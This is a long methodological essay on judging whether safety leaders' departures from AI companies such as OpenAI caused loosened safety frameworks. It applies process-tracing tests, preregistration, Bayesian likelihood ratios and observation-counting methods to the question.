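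People can leave a company long after their reason for leaving arises. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving OpenAI before November 2023, when the board dismissed and quickly reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The removal of three safety-minded board members at that time "sort of sealed the deal", he said. He quit in April 2024. A search for his reasons that covered only the three months before he left would have missed the board members' removal.

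Executives can also anticipate departures, which complicates the rule about decision dates. If a leader gives notice in January and leaves in March, colleagues may settle on a looser framework in February because they know the main objector will soon be gone. The departure comes after the decision, but the expectation of it helped cause the decision. The useful date for a departure is therefore when the people drafting the framework learned of it, which may be before any public announcement. An unannounced plan to remove someone could make that date earlier still.

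### What else timing can show

Order is only one aspect of timing. The political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse argued in 2011, with examples from the end of communist rule, that duration, tempo, acceleration and timing help researchers predict which causal mechanisms can unfold and tell one causal sequence from another. Duration is probably the most useful for studying a framework. If a company needs at least three months to draft and approve a new version, a departure three weeks before publication came too late to have started the process, though it might still have changed a clause or sped up the final steps. Acceleration can also help. A draft that sat untouched for six months and then went through in two weeks after the leader left is more consistent with the departure having removed opposition than a draft that kept to its schedule. Both clues require knowing the company's normal pace,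 which earlier revisions may give some idea of.

Short windows also miss slow causes. Pierson (2000), in *Not Just What, but When*, criticised social scientists for taking a "snapshot" of political life and argued that removing a factor from its place in a sequence often distorts its significance. The importance of one safety leader's exit may depend on how many others have already gone, since losing the last person who could object may remove every obstacle to a change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power. If that is right, his reassignment in July 2024 may have mattered more to the framework of April 2025 than Candela's move did, but a three-month window would include only Candela's.

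## Which evidence rules an explanation out, and which confirms it?

Dates can show that a departure came too late to affect a revision, but showing that it did affect one almost always requires evidence from inside the company. Proof that the departed leader had supported the change would rule out the explanation that the departure removed an opponent. That explanation would gain little from proof that the leader had argued against the change, because leaders often lose such arguments while still at the company.

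Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, a memo on method edited for journalists, accounts for this with two properties of evidence. Evidence is *certain* if it must exist when the explanation is true, and *unique* if it would not exist when the explanation is false. In practice, he counts evidence as unique if none of the other known explanations predicts it. Combining the two properties gives four tests:

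| Test | Must the evidence exist if the explanation is true? | Would it exist if the explanation were false? | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | Quite possibly | Supports the explanation slightly | Weakens it slightly |
| Hoop | Yes | Quite possibly | Keeps it alive, with little support | Rules it out |
| Smoking gun | No | Almost certainly not | Strongly confirms it | Weakens it very little |
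| Doubly decisive | Yes | Almost certainly not | Strongly confirms it | Rules it out |

Van Evera takes most of his examples from crime. Whether a murder suspect was in town on the day of the murder is a hoop test. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but many innocent people were in town too. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shooting is almost certainly guilty, though most murderers are never seen that way. A bank security camera that records the robbers' faces can prove a suspect guilty or innocent.

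Van Evera's 1997 book, *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, gives the lack of a written order from Hitler for the Holocaust as an example of a straw in the wind. If Hitler ordered the Holocaust, there should probably be a written record of the order, but the lack of one does little to clear him, since he could have given the order aloud. Van Evera says that doubly decisive tests are rare and that researchers, unfortunately, mostly have straws in the wind to work with.

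Both properties are matters of degree, so much evidence falls between the four types. Evidence that seems to rule out an explanation can also be wrong, since an alibi can be false and a company can put the wrong date on a document.

### Hard and easy tests

In Mahoney's (2012) *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, passing a hoop test is necessary for an explanation to be true, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. Mahoney points out that each test relies on a generalisation that the investigator brings to the case. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, for instance, reasoned that peasants need some land and some independence from landlords to form strong communities. She concluded that strong peasant communities did not exist in Prussia east of the Elbe, because peasants there had tiny plots at most and landlords supervised them closely. If peasants can sometimes organise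 without land, hers is only a straw-in-the-wind test, and failing it does not rule out strong communities.

Arguments about departures also rely on generalisations, which usually go unstated. One is that people do not resign in protest against a policy they support. This is close to a truism, so it gives the protest explanation a good hoop test. Another is that people who strongly oppose a policy resign over it, but this is false so often that we can infer little about a leader's views from their decision to stay.

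Mahoney argues that passing a hoop test is stronger evidence when the required condition is rare, whereas earlier methodologists had held that passing shows little. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen claimed that women had relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If that was true, women there should have been fairly literate and long-lived, and they were. This was unusual in India and in other very poor countries, so passing the test was good evidence for the claim. It would have shown nothing if the same had been true everywhere in India.

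If a departure caused a policy change by removing opposition, the leader who left must have had a say over the change. This is a hoop test. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Preparedness team maintained the document, so the team's head would pass almost automatically. Evidence that a head of ethics had been able to block a change to the cybersecurity thresholds would be much more surprising, and would support the explanation more.

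Failing a smoking-gun test usually means little because most smoking guns are rare, but it counts for more when the missing evidence is of a common kind. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala consumed few calories. They lacked good calorie data, but widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed low consumption. Such undernutrition was common across India but comparatively rare in Kerala, which counted heavily against the idea.

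Executives seldom write down that a colleague's exit has cleared the way for a policy, so the lack of such a message is little reason to doubt that the departure removed opposition to the policy. Critical comments from the departed leader in the margins of a draft would prove that the leader objected, and people who object to a draft usually leave some. If an investigator has every version of a much-annotated draft and finds no objection from the leader, the leader probably did not object.

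These tests can establish facts, but the investigator also has to show that one fact led to another. Mahoney does this by examining an intermediate step. Suppose someone claims that the revision would not have happened without the departure. The hoop test uses a step that was enough by itself to produce the revision, such as a direct order from the chief executive. If the chief executive would have given the order anyway, the revision would have happened without the departure, and the claim fails.

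The smoking-gun test uses a step that the revision could not have happened without. Suppose the company's rules required the head of safety to sign any new framework, and the leader refused to. If the revision could not take effect without the signature, and only a new head of safety would sign, then the revision could not have happened without the departure. The sociologist Barrington Moore argued in this way that England would not have become a democracy without the enclosure of its farmland. Enclosure destroyed the traditional peasantry, and he had concluded from countries such as Germany, Japan, Russia and China that democracy could not develop alongside a powerful peasantry. Both links have to hold, and at an AI company the weaker one is probably the signature requirement, because executives who write the rules can usually change them.

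### What each explanation should leave behind

The same reasoning suggests what to look for under each of the six explanations of a departure-revision pair.

| Explanation | Hoops: it fails without these | Smoking guns: any of these nearly proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed opposition | The leader opposed the change and had a say over it. The company settled the change after learning that the leader was going. | An executive's message that the change can proceed now that the leader has gone. A draft that the company rejected on the leader's objection and adopted unaltered after the departure. |
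| Protest | The leader opposed the change, and knew of it or expected it before deciding to leave. | Messages in which the leader threatens to resign unless the company drops the change. |
| Common cause | The third event came before both the departure and the revision, and affected the people behind each. | A board paper that orders both the leader's move and the new framework in response to that event. |
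| New author | The new person took up the framework before the company settled its text. | A proposal the person wrote before joining, with clauses that nobody at the company had yet suggested. |
| Handover | The leader worked on the revision and had mostly finished before moving. | An agreement, made during the drafting, that the leader would move once it was done. |
| Coincidence | The leader left for reasons unrelated to the framework or to whatever prompted the revision. | Proof that the leader, who had no quarrel with the new text, decided to leave because of a family illness after the company had settled it. |

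The *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* also tests any explanation of human decisions by whether people spoke and acted as the explanation implies. If commercial competition causes war, leaders who choose war should voice commercial concerns. If a competitor's new model caused a revision, executives should have talked about the competitor while they were deciding. Mentioning the competitor in the public announcement is weaker evidence, because a company can choose which reasons to give after it has decided.

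Removed opposition is the explanation that commentators most often have in mind, and it has five candidate hoops:

- Someone proposed the change before the leader left.
- The leader had a say over it.
- The leader opposed it.
- The revision goes in the direction that the leader resisted.
- The company made the decision after learning of the departure.

Some of these tests are less strict than they look. Colleagues who know that a leader will object may keep an idea to themselves until the leader has gone. The records would then contain neither a proposal nor an objection, even though the departure made the change possible. An investigator can allow for this by asking whether anyone *wanted* the change before the departure, but that is much harder to disprove, so the test becomes easier to pass.

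The direction of the revision can mislead too. Van Evera warns that a test can be unfair to a true explanation if another force masks the effect. Suppose a company drops a commitment its departed safety leader had defended, and in the same month a new law requires stricter reporting. The framework as a whole may have become stricter, and an investigator who looked only at the overall direction would wrongly reject removed opposition as the explanation. The investigator should apply this test to each clause separately.

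Evidence that the leader opposed the change rules out handover as the explanation for the clause in question. But no amount of this evidence can distinguish removed opposition from protest, because both explanations require that the leader opposed the change.

The two smoking guns also hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a company rejects a draft in January because the safety leader objects, the leader leaves in May, and the company adopts the draft unchanged in June. This shows that the leader's objection was once enough to stop the change. But if executives revived the draft in April and the leader resigned because of it, the departure was a protest against the change, not its cause. If a competitor released a much stronger model in May, the executives might have overruled the leader in June anyway. The draft is a smoking gun only if it was still rejected when the leader left and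 nothing else had changed.

### The same evidence against different rivals

Suppose a safety leader gives the new policy as the reason for leaving in a resignation letter. If coincidence is the only rival to the protest explanation, the letter is close to a smoking gun for protest. People who leave for unrelated reasons rarely blame a policy, though someone leaving for a better-paid job might prefer to give a principled reason. The letter is almost as strong as evidence against the handover explanation, because people don't often resign over documents they wrote, though they might if colleagues rewrote the draft.

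The letter is much less useful for ruling out a common cause. A competitor's success might lead executives both to cut safety research and to loosen the framework. The leader might dislike both decisions and have left over the cuts alone, but still blame the new policy in the letter because outsiders can read the policy and know nothing about the budget. The letter is about as likely in this case as it is when the policy alone drove the leader out, so it cannot distinguish the two. An offer by the leader to stay if the company withdrew the revision would be better evidence.

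The type of test therefore depends on the rival explanation, so an investigator should write the rival beside each item of evidence. A smoking gun may no longer be one if somebody thinks of a new rival. For example, an executive's message that "we can go ahead now" would no longer look conclusive if it emerged that the lawyers had approved the text the same morning. A message that mentions the leader by name is less vulnerable to this problem.

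The type of test also depends on what the investigator assumes. Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a violent blow to the head kills a racehorse trainer. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, is timid. If the investigator assumes that a timid man would never strike such a blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is cleared. If the investigator thinks it only unlikely, Simpson's timidity is straw-in-the-wind evidence and he remains a suspect.

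Collier also cites another story, in which Watson calls the link between two events an amazing coincidence and Holmes insists that the odds against a coincidence are enormous. The events turn out to be only slightly connected, so Watson was closer to the truth. Someone who reasons like Holmes will treat a departure shortly before a revision as strong evidence that one caused the other, but at a company that loses several safety leaders a year, the timing is only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

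### Confirming one explanation without refuting another

In Collier's summary of the tests, passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Rohlfing (2014) objects that evidence can be unique to one explanation, in the sense that no other explanation predicts it, without contradicting the others.

He illustrates this with Daniel Ziblatt's study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Fraud was more likely where a few people owned most of the land. Landowners might have taken over the local administration that ran the elections, or they might have threatened the people who depended on them. A landowner's appointment as head of the administration is evidence of a takeover but not of threats. Because a landowner could do both, proof of a takeover doesn't show whether there were also threats, so Ziblatt looked for evidence of each separately.

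Rohlfing contrasts this with Joseph Grieco's study of international trade negotiations. One theory held that governments care whether they gain more than other countries, and the other that they are satisfied with any gain for themselves. These theories contradict each other, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. Rohlfing recommends adding mutual exclusiveness as a third property alongside certainty and uniqueness, which would turn the four types of test into eight.

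The distinction matters for departures because most of the six explanations are compatible, so evidence that confirms one need not rule out another. Proof that a recruit wrote every clause of the new framework would not rule out removed opposition, even though none of the other five explanations predicts that the recruit wrote it. Proof that the company approved the final text before anyone knew the leader was leaving would contradict removed opposition, whoever wrote the text.

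Mahoney notes in a footnote that a doubly decisive test is really several tests, because the investigator has to apply a separate generalisation to each explanation, even if the same document serves for all of them. For example, a board paper might prove that competition caused the revision. Whether it also refutes the removed-opposition explanation depends on whether the executives needed the leader gone before they could act on that pressure.

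Collier thinks investigators can sometimes reach the same certainty by combining weaker tests. Holmes clears two suspects and concludes that the horse killed the trainer, although the direct evidence against the horse is mostly straw-in-the-wind evidence. Elimination works here because one blow killed the trainer and Holmes had a complete list of suspects. A policy revision can have several causes at once, and the investigator's list may omit the right one. Ruling out protest and handover therefore does not establish removed opposition as the cause.

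### Writing the tests down first

Someone can easily misuse these tests when interpreting farewell posts. Suppose a commentator already believes that a company loosened its framework because a safety leader left. The commentator would take a bitter farewell as proof of a quarrel, a warm one as a sign that the leader was too polite to mention the quarrel, and the absence of one as suspicious. Since the commentator would have counted any behaviour in favour of the explanation, the leader's actual behaviour is no evidence for it.

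Van Evera makes the same complaint about theories that fit every possible event and so can't be tested. He adds that disputes over interpretation often arise because people disagree about what a theory predicts. An investigator can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down, before reading the evidence, what each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

Nosek et al. (2017), in *Preregistration revolution*, argue for *preregistration* across science, meaning that researchers set out their questions and analysis plan before they see the outcomes. This helps separate predictions, which researchers test with new observations, from *postdictions*, which they build from observations they already have. Confusing the two makes findings less credible, and hindsight bias, the feeling that one expected the result all along, makes the mistake hard to avoid.

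An entry for a departure-revision pair could be short. It might test removed opposition against protest for a single clause. If the minutes show that the company approved the clause before learning that the leader was leaving, the investigator will drop removed opposition for that clause. If they show that the matter was still undecided then, removed opposition remains possible. If the minutes are missing, the test favors neither explanation. The last rule may be the most useful, because investigators may be tempted to treat a missing document as a concealed one.

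Preregistration is harder when the events have already happened, because the dates and official announcements are public by the time anyone studies a departure. Jacobs (2019) found little sustained work on whether such safeguards could help researchers who test explanations of past events. Nosek et al. think preregistration can still be useful when the data already exist. An investigator could list what they have already read and set tests in advance for evidence they have not seen, such as interviews or documents that a court may release. They could also ask a colleague who doesn't know who left to judge whether a clause became stricter or looser.

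Some researchers object that qualitative work is too flexible for a fixed plan. *Preregistering qualitative research* (2023) argues that researchers can use the plan to track how their thinking changes and to check their subjectivity. Preregistration could also help counter the tendency of some results to go unpublished. That seems relevant to departures, since newspapers have little reason to report a finding that a resignation had nothing to do with a new policy.

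Mahoney agrees that, on some views of evidence, a test is especially strong if the investigator designed it before looking. But he also defends tests that investigators devise after finding something unexpected, as detectives often do. A board paper ordering both a leader's removal and a new framework would be strong evidence of a common cause even if nobody had thought to look for it. Writing tests down in advance matters most for ambiguous evidence such as farewell posts, which readers can easily interpret to fit what they already believe.

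## How can the weight of evidence be put into numbers?

An investigator of a departure usually has several pieces of evidence of different strengths, and some of them point in opposite directions. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, is a way to combine them. For two rival explanations, Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, write it as

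posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how plausible the investigator finds one explanation relative to its rival before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Odds of 1 to 3 mean a probability of 25%, and even odds mean 50%.

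The strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, so improbable evidence can still be strong. Suppose the chance that an executive would write "we can go ahead now that she's gone" is 1 in 100 if the departure removed an obstacle to a policy change, and 1 in 1,000 if it didn't. Finding that message would multiply by ten the odds that the departure removed an obstacle, even though the message is unlikely either way.

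Evidence that fits two explanations can still favour one of them. Fairfield and Charman give an example from climate policy. One theory holds that governments act on climate change when they expect other countries to act too, and another holds that domestic interest groups decide climate policy. John Howard's government in Australia resisted ratifying the Kyoto Protocol and gave the absence of the United States as its reason. Both theories can account for this, but if domestic interests were behind the decision, the government could have given other excuses, such as the price of energy. The reason it gave is therefore weak to moderate evidence for the first theory.

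Fairfield and Charman advise estimating a ratio by imagining a world in which each explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be there. Few researchers do this. Fairfield and Charman found 56 relevant articles in two leading journals of environmental politics, of which 10 tried to weigh rival explanations against concrete evidence. None assessed which explanation made the evidence more likely.

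### Decibels and the four tests

In *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, Fairfield and Charman convert likelihood ratios to decibels, the unit people use for loudness. The weight of a piece of evidence in decibels is 10 × log₁₀ of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, and each tenfold increase adds 10 dB. Evidence against the explanation has a negative value. Investigators can then add weights instead of multiplying ratios, and can compare very strong and very weak evidence on one scale.

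López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest about 30 dB for a smoking gun and 3 to 7 dB for ordinary supporting evidence. They note that Fairfield and Charman give 30 dB to the lame sheep in "Silver Blaze", which the trainer had injured as practice for laming the horse.

Van Evera's four tests have natural places on this scale. The probabilities below are invented to show roughly where:

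| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | +1.8 dB | −1.8 dB |
| Hoop | 99.9% | 50% | +3 dB | −27 dB |
| Smoking gun | 10% | 0.01% | +30 dB | −0.5 dB |
| Doubly decisive | 99.9% | 0.1% | +30 dB | −30 dB |

Passing a hoop test is worth more if the evidence would be rare under the rival explanation. If the chance of seeing it under the rival were 10%, instead of the 50% in the table's second row, passing would be worth 10 dB. This puts numbers on Mahoney's point about women in Kerala.

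Under each explanation, the probabilities of a bitter farewell post, a warm one and none at all must add up to 100%, so these three outcomes cannot all raise the odds of a quarrel.

Fairfield and Charman regard the four tests as dispensable. Fairfield had used the tests in an earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, and an appendix to *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) replaces them with explicit Bayesian analysis. The test names are still useful for deciding what to look for, but the numbers are more useful when several findings conflict.

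### An invented example

Suppose a safety leader leaves a company and the company loosens its safety framework two months later. The explanation under examination is removed opposition, and the rival is that the company would have made the same revision anyway, for other reasons. The case and its numbers are invented. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3 against removed opposition and finds three pieces of evidence:

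- The departure came within three months before the revision. If removed opposition made such a match certain, and there was a 53% chance of a match by coincidence, as at a company that loses three safety leaders a year, the ratio is 1/0.53, or 1.9.
- Minutes show that the leader had blocked the change the previous year. The investigator thinks such minutes eight times as likely under removed opposition, so the ratio is 8.
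- A draft of the new text was finished before the departure. The investigator thinks this five times as likely if the company was going to revise the framework anyway, so the ratio is 0.2.

The three ratios multiply to 3.04, and 3.04 × 1/3 gives posterior odds of 1.01 to 1, or a probability of about 50%. In decibels, the sum is −4.8 + 2.8 + 9.0 − 7.0 = 0. The evidence has tripled the odds of removed opposition, so the investigator, who began by thinking it unlikely, now thinks it about as likely as not.

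Someone else could reasonably choose other numbers. This table changes one at a time and leaves the rest alone:

| Number changed | Lower value | Resulting probability | Higher value | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds (1 to 3) | 1 to 10 | 23% | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| Closeness in time (1.9) | 1.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 71% |
| Minutes (8) | 3 | 28% | 20 | 72% |
| Finished draft (0.2) | 0.05 | 20% | 0.5 | 72% |

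The values for closeness in time correspond to companies that lose 5.8 safety leaders a year and one a year. The probability of removed opposition is 2% if all four numbers take their lower values and 98% if all four take their higher values. An investigator who reports only "about even" therefore leaves out the wide range of probabilities, which readers need to know.

The calculation also shows how much more evidence the investigator needs. To reach 90%, the odds have to rise to 9 to 1. That would take a new piece of evidence with a ratio of about 9, which is more than another straw in the wind would provide.

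Fairfield and Charman recommend concentrating on the evidence and letting readers supply their own prior odds, because people's background knowledge varies so much. A reader who thinks companies usually change their policies for commercial reasons can start at 1 to 10 and use the same three ratios. Even if that reader and one who starts at even odds agreed on the ratios, they would reach different conclusions, but they would know that they disagree about companies in general and not about the minutes.

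The rival explanation in the example combines protest with other possibilities, which makes its probabilities harder to judge. Suppose the minutes had a 40% chance of existing under removed opposition, 20% under protest and 1.25% under the other possibilities, and that protest accounts for a fifth of the rival's probability. The chance under the rival as a whole is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%, and the ratio is 40% / 5% = 8. If protest accounted for half of the rival's probability, the ratio would be only 3.8.

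The minutes also change the mixture of possibilities within the rival hypothesis. Protest seemed minor at the start, but it now accounts for 80% of the rival's remaining probability because the minutes fit the other possibilities so badly. The next piece of evidence therefore has to be judged mainly against protest.

### Two reports from one source

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. News reports about AI companies often don't meet this condition.

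Suppose that instead of minutes the investigator has two newspaper articles, each reporting that the leader had blocked the change. If each article has a ratio of 8 and the investigator multiplies them, the combined ratio is 64, and the probability of removed opposition in the example is 89%, compared with 50% for one article. But if both reporters relied on the same former employee, the second article would have appeared whether or not the employee was right. Its ratio, given the first article, is about 1, so the combined ratio is about 8 and the probability stays at 50%.

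Each ratio must take account of the evidence already counted, so the investigator should ask how likely the second article is under each explanation *given the first*. If the second reporter also saw a copy of the minutes, the second article adds something, though perhaps less than another factor of 8.

The example's numbers break this rule. A finished draft counted against removed opposition because it suggested that the company had already decided. But the minutes show that the leader had blocked the change, and a blocked change often leaves behind a finished, unused draft. Given the minutes, the draft is weaker evidence against removed opposition than it was alone. If its ratio is then 0.5 instead of 0.2, the probability is 72% instead of 50%.

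An investigator who read the draft first should reach the same answer. The draft would have a ratio of 0.2, and the minutes, which now explain why a finished text was left unused, would have a ratio of 20 instead of 8. The combined ratio is 4 in either order. But someone who judges each item once and never goes back can easily reach a different answer depending on which they read first.

### Deriving a clue's value from a causal model

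The investigator in the example simply judged how much weight to give the minutes. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs have looked for a less arbitrary way to set such numbers. In the note he added in 2019, Collier credits their 2015 article with turning the two yes-or-no properties behind his four tests into continuous scales. In that article, the researcher considers whether the cause produced the outcome, prevented it, or made no difference, and states how likely a clue would be in each type of case. Their 2023 book, *Integrated Inferences*, derives the value of a clue from a causal model, which sets out which events can affect which others and how likely each possible response is.

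In a small invented model, a leader's departure can affect a revision only by removing an objection at the meeting that approves the text. There are three possibilities for objections: someone would object whether or not the leader was there, nobody would object either way, or only the leader would object. There are also three kinds of executives: those who would adopt the change regardless of objections, those who would never adopt it, and those who would adopt it only if nobody objected. For simplicity, the model treats the nine combinations as equally likely.

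The leader left and the company adopted the change, which rules out four of the nine: the three in which the executives would never adopt the change, and the one in which someone would always object and the executives would give way to any objection. The departure caused the change in only one of the remaining five, where the leader was the only objector and the executives would adopt the change only if no one objected. The probability of removed opposition is therefore 20%.

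The investigator then obtains the minutes of the approval meeting. If they record an objection, the only combination left is the one in which the executives ignored objections, so the departure made no difference. If they record none, four combinations are left, and the probability that the departure made a difference rises to 25%. The lack of an objection is therefore a hoop test, a classification that follows from the combinations without a separate judgment by the investigator. Passing it has a likelihood ratio of 4/3, or 1.2 dB.

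The result depends on the assumed probabilities. If there is a 60% chance that someone at this company would object whoever held the post, a 30% chance that only the leader would object, and a 10% chance that nobody would, then an unopposed meeting raises the probability from 21% to 38%, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. An unopposed meeting is stronger evidence at a company where people usually object.

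A causal model makes it harder to give a clue a weight that contradicts the investigator's own account of events, but drawing the model and filling in the probabilities still takes judgement. This one leaves out a common cause. If a competitor's release could have both driven the leader out and made the executives ignore objections, the departure and the executives' attitude would no longer be independent, and all of these figures would change.

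### Do analysts' own weights inflate their confidence?

Critics of the Bayesian approach worry about researchers' freedom to choose ratios. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examined supporters' claims that the approach lets researchers engage fully with rival explanations, that the order in which they consider evidence is irrelevant, and that it guards against confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. She found the approach useful for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concluded that in its current state it introduces more bias than it corrects. According to López and colleagues' summary, she argues in part that researchers who set the strength of their own evidence can easily inflate the result.

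The danger is greatest when there are many small pieces of evidence. If an investigator who favours the removed-opposition explanation rounds the likelihood ratios of ten worthless observations up from 1 to 1.5, together they multiply the odds by about 58.

In a reply, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, took a much more positive view of what the method can do for qualitative research. They thought some of the doubts came from misunderstandings about whether hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, how to judge the import of evidence and how to compare more than two explanations. Fairfield and Charman later added the practical defence that a critic can dispute each stated ratio. When they did this to a study of why big oil companies support carbon pricing, their reading of the evidence diverged from the study's conclusion.

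Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, replied by asking, more simply, whether the literature gives a reasonable scholar the tools to do a rigorous analysis in the most straightforward case. She tested this by working through a murder case. She has complained throughout that the method's practice is far from its principles.

Writing down likelihood ratios doesn't make them right, and decimals can make a guess look more reliable than it is. But writing that a resignation "strongly suggests" a company was about to loosen its policy also assigns a weight to the evidence, in a form that is much harder to check. For a departure, the sensible compromise is probably to publish a range for each ratio, with the reason for it, and to treat a conclusion as settled only if it holds at the unfavourable end of the ranges.

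### Counting observations in an urn

Another option is to count how many observations favour each side, without weighting them. López and Bowers model a test of this kind on Fisher's tea experiment, discussed earlier.

Suppose two interviews both support the researcher's explanation. López and Bowers imagine an urn that contains these two observations and three unseen ones that support the rival explanation, so that the rival has the smallest possible majority. There are ten ways to draw two observations from the five, and only one yields both interviews, so the p-value is at most 1 in 10, or 0.10. A larger majority for the rival would lower this figure, to 0.015 if there were ten rival observations instead of three.

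If the researcher has seven supporting observations and three for the rival, the urn contains seven supporting observations and eight for the rival, and the p-value is at most 0.019. The p-value is how often a researcher would find evidence this favourable if the rival were true. It is not the probability that the rival is true, which would also depend on the prior odds.

López and Bowers apply the test to a policy change in Uruguay. A left-wing government had paid cash transfers to poor families since 2005 but did little to enforce the rule that the children must attend school and get health checks. In 2013 it began to enforce the rule. One explanation is that the government was losing better-off voters to the opposition. A rival explanation is that officials had learned that enforcement worked. López and Bowers judged that seven of eight observations favoured the electoral explanation,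 which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

That figure depends heavily on how they sorted the evidence. One of the seven observations is that officials held press conferences to advertise the enforcement, but a government that had learned enforcement worked might well advertise it too. Moving this observation to the other column raises the p-value about 13-fold, to 0.016. The electoral explanation still looks better, but a researcher with fewer observations would have less room for such an error.

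### A range instead of a single number

López and Bowers, now with Daniel Gajardo Cooper, turned to Bayes factors in 2026. A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio of a whole body of evidence. They begin with an invented study of whether elites or weak institutions caused a democracy to collapse. Of its twelve observations, nine point to the elites, including a secret memo about helping the autocrat to power, and three point to the institutions.

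One analyst gives each ordinary observation a likelihood ratio of 5 in the direction it points, and the memo 50. The Bayes factor is 5⁸ × 50 ÷ 5³ = 156,250. A colleague gives the ordinary observations only 1.5 each and the memo 2, so the Bayes factor is 1.5⁸ × 2 ÷ 1.5³, or 15.2. With even prior odds, the analyst is 99.999% sure that the elites were responsible and the colleague is 94% sure. The analyst's Bayes factor is about 10,000 times the colleague's, although they agree on which way every observation points.

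López and colleagues replace the weights with an assumption about all the observations that the researcher could have made, including those the researcher missed. Let *θ* be the share of these that favour the researcher's explanation. The explanation implies that *θ* is more than a half, and the rival that it is a half or less. For any value of *θ*, the probability of finding nine favourable observations out of twelve is

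220 × *θ*⁹ × (1 − *θ*)³

where 220 is the number of ways to choose nine items from twelve. The researcher averages this over every value of *θ* above a half, giving each value equal weight, and gets 0.147. For the rival, there are two calculations:

- The *uniform-weights* version averages over every value up to a half, in the same way. The probability is 0.0071, so the Bayes factor is 0.147/0.0071, or 20.67.
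- The *worst-case* version uses the single value that suits the rival best, which is exactly a half. The probability is 0.0537, so the Bayes factor is 2.73.

The same figures can be calculated from whole numbers, without averaging. For *k* favourable observations out of *N*, *S* is the sum of the first *k* + 1 numbers in the row of Pascal's triangle that starts 1, *N* + 1. For nine of twelve, that row starts 1, 13, 78, ..., *S* is 7,814, and the whole row adds up to 8,192. The uniform-weights factor is 7,814 ÷ (8,192 − 7,814) = 20.67, and the worst-case factor is 7,814 ÷ (13 × 220) = 2.73.

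López and colleagues propose setting the rival explanation aside only if the worst-case factor is above 1 and the uniform-weights factor is at least 20. A count of nine out of twelve observations barely passes. If a critic moves one observation to the other side, the worst-case factor is 1.1 but the uniform-weights factor is only 6.5, so the rival can't be set aside. The threshold of 20 is a statistical convention that corresponds to a probability of about 95% if the prior odds are even. With prior odds of 1 to 3, the same factor gives only 87%.

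Weighting all values of *θ* equally is also a choice. A researcher who expects plenty of evidence for both sides, whichever is right, might put more weight on values near a half, which López and colleagues find lowers the uniform-weights factor from 20.67 to 7.35. One who expects lopsided evidence could get a factor of 28.08. The worst-case factor protects against other choices about the rival explanation, but not about the researcher's own.

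### What counting loses

Counting pieces of evidence gives a dated board paper the same weight as an anonymous remark. For the invented departure, two pieces support removed opposition and one counts against it, so counting yields factors of 2.2 and 0.9. This result fails both thresholds, and would still fail them if one of the two supporting pieces were a confession by the chief executive.

López and colleagues tried their method on six published studies, one of which illustrates the problem. Tommaso Pavone and Øyvind Stiansen argued that Norwegian policymakers changed a social-benefits reform in 2019 to avoid a court challenge. They had found a letter that gave the threat of litigation as the reason, the only smoking gun in the six studies. Yet their study had the lowest Bayes factors, 4.16 and 0.83, because seven observations favoured the argument and four did not.

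Researchers can correct for this by counting a strong observation several times. If the Norwegian letter counts as five observations, the factors rise to 25.04 and 2.89, and the study passes. This brings back the judgement that counting was meant to avoid, but only for one item, and readers can see how much the result depends on it. The method has no similar built-in correction for a failed hoop test, which should rule out the explanation however many observations favour it.

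Counts are also easy to inflate, because an investigator can treat one set of minutes as a single observation or as five, one for each remark. Four observations that all favour one explanation give factors of 31 and 6.2, which is enough to pass, so four news articles about a resignation could appear to settle the matter. If the articles share a source, they are closer to one observation, which gives factors of 3 and 1.5.

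Even weak dependence between observations reduces the weight of the evidence. López and colleagues calculate that the uniform-weights factor falls from 20.67 to 13.78 if every pair of the twelve observations has a correlation of 0.02, and to 2.21 if the correlation is 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 doesn't seem especially high for a company where a few people wrote most of the documents and talked to most of the reporters.

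The method also leaves out any observation that favours both sides or neither. This makes it a poor fit for a departure-revision pair, because many of the possible explanations can be true together.

The last difficulty is bias in the search. López and colleagues describe it with *ω*, which is how many times as likely the researcher is to find an observation that favours the explanation as one that favours the rival. If nine of twelve observations favour the explanation, an *ω* of just 1.01 brings the uniform-weights factor down to 20, and the researcher can no longer set the rival aside. If the memo counts as ten observations, the researcher can set the rival aside until *ω* reaches 2.33.

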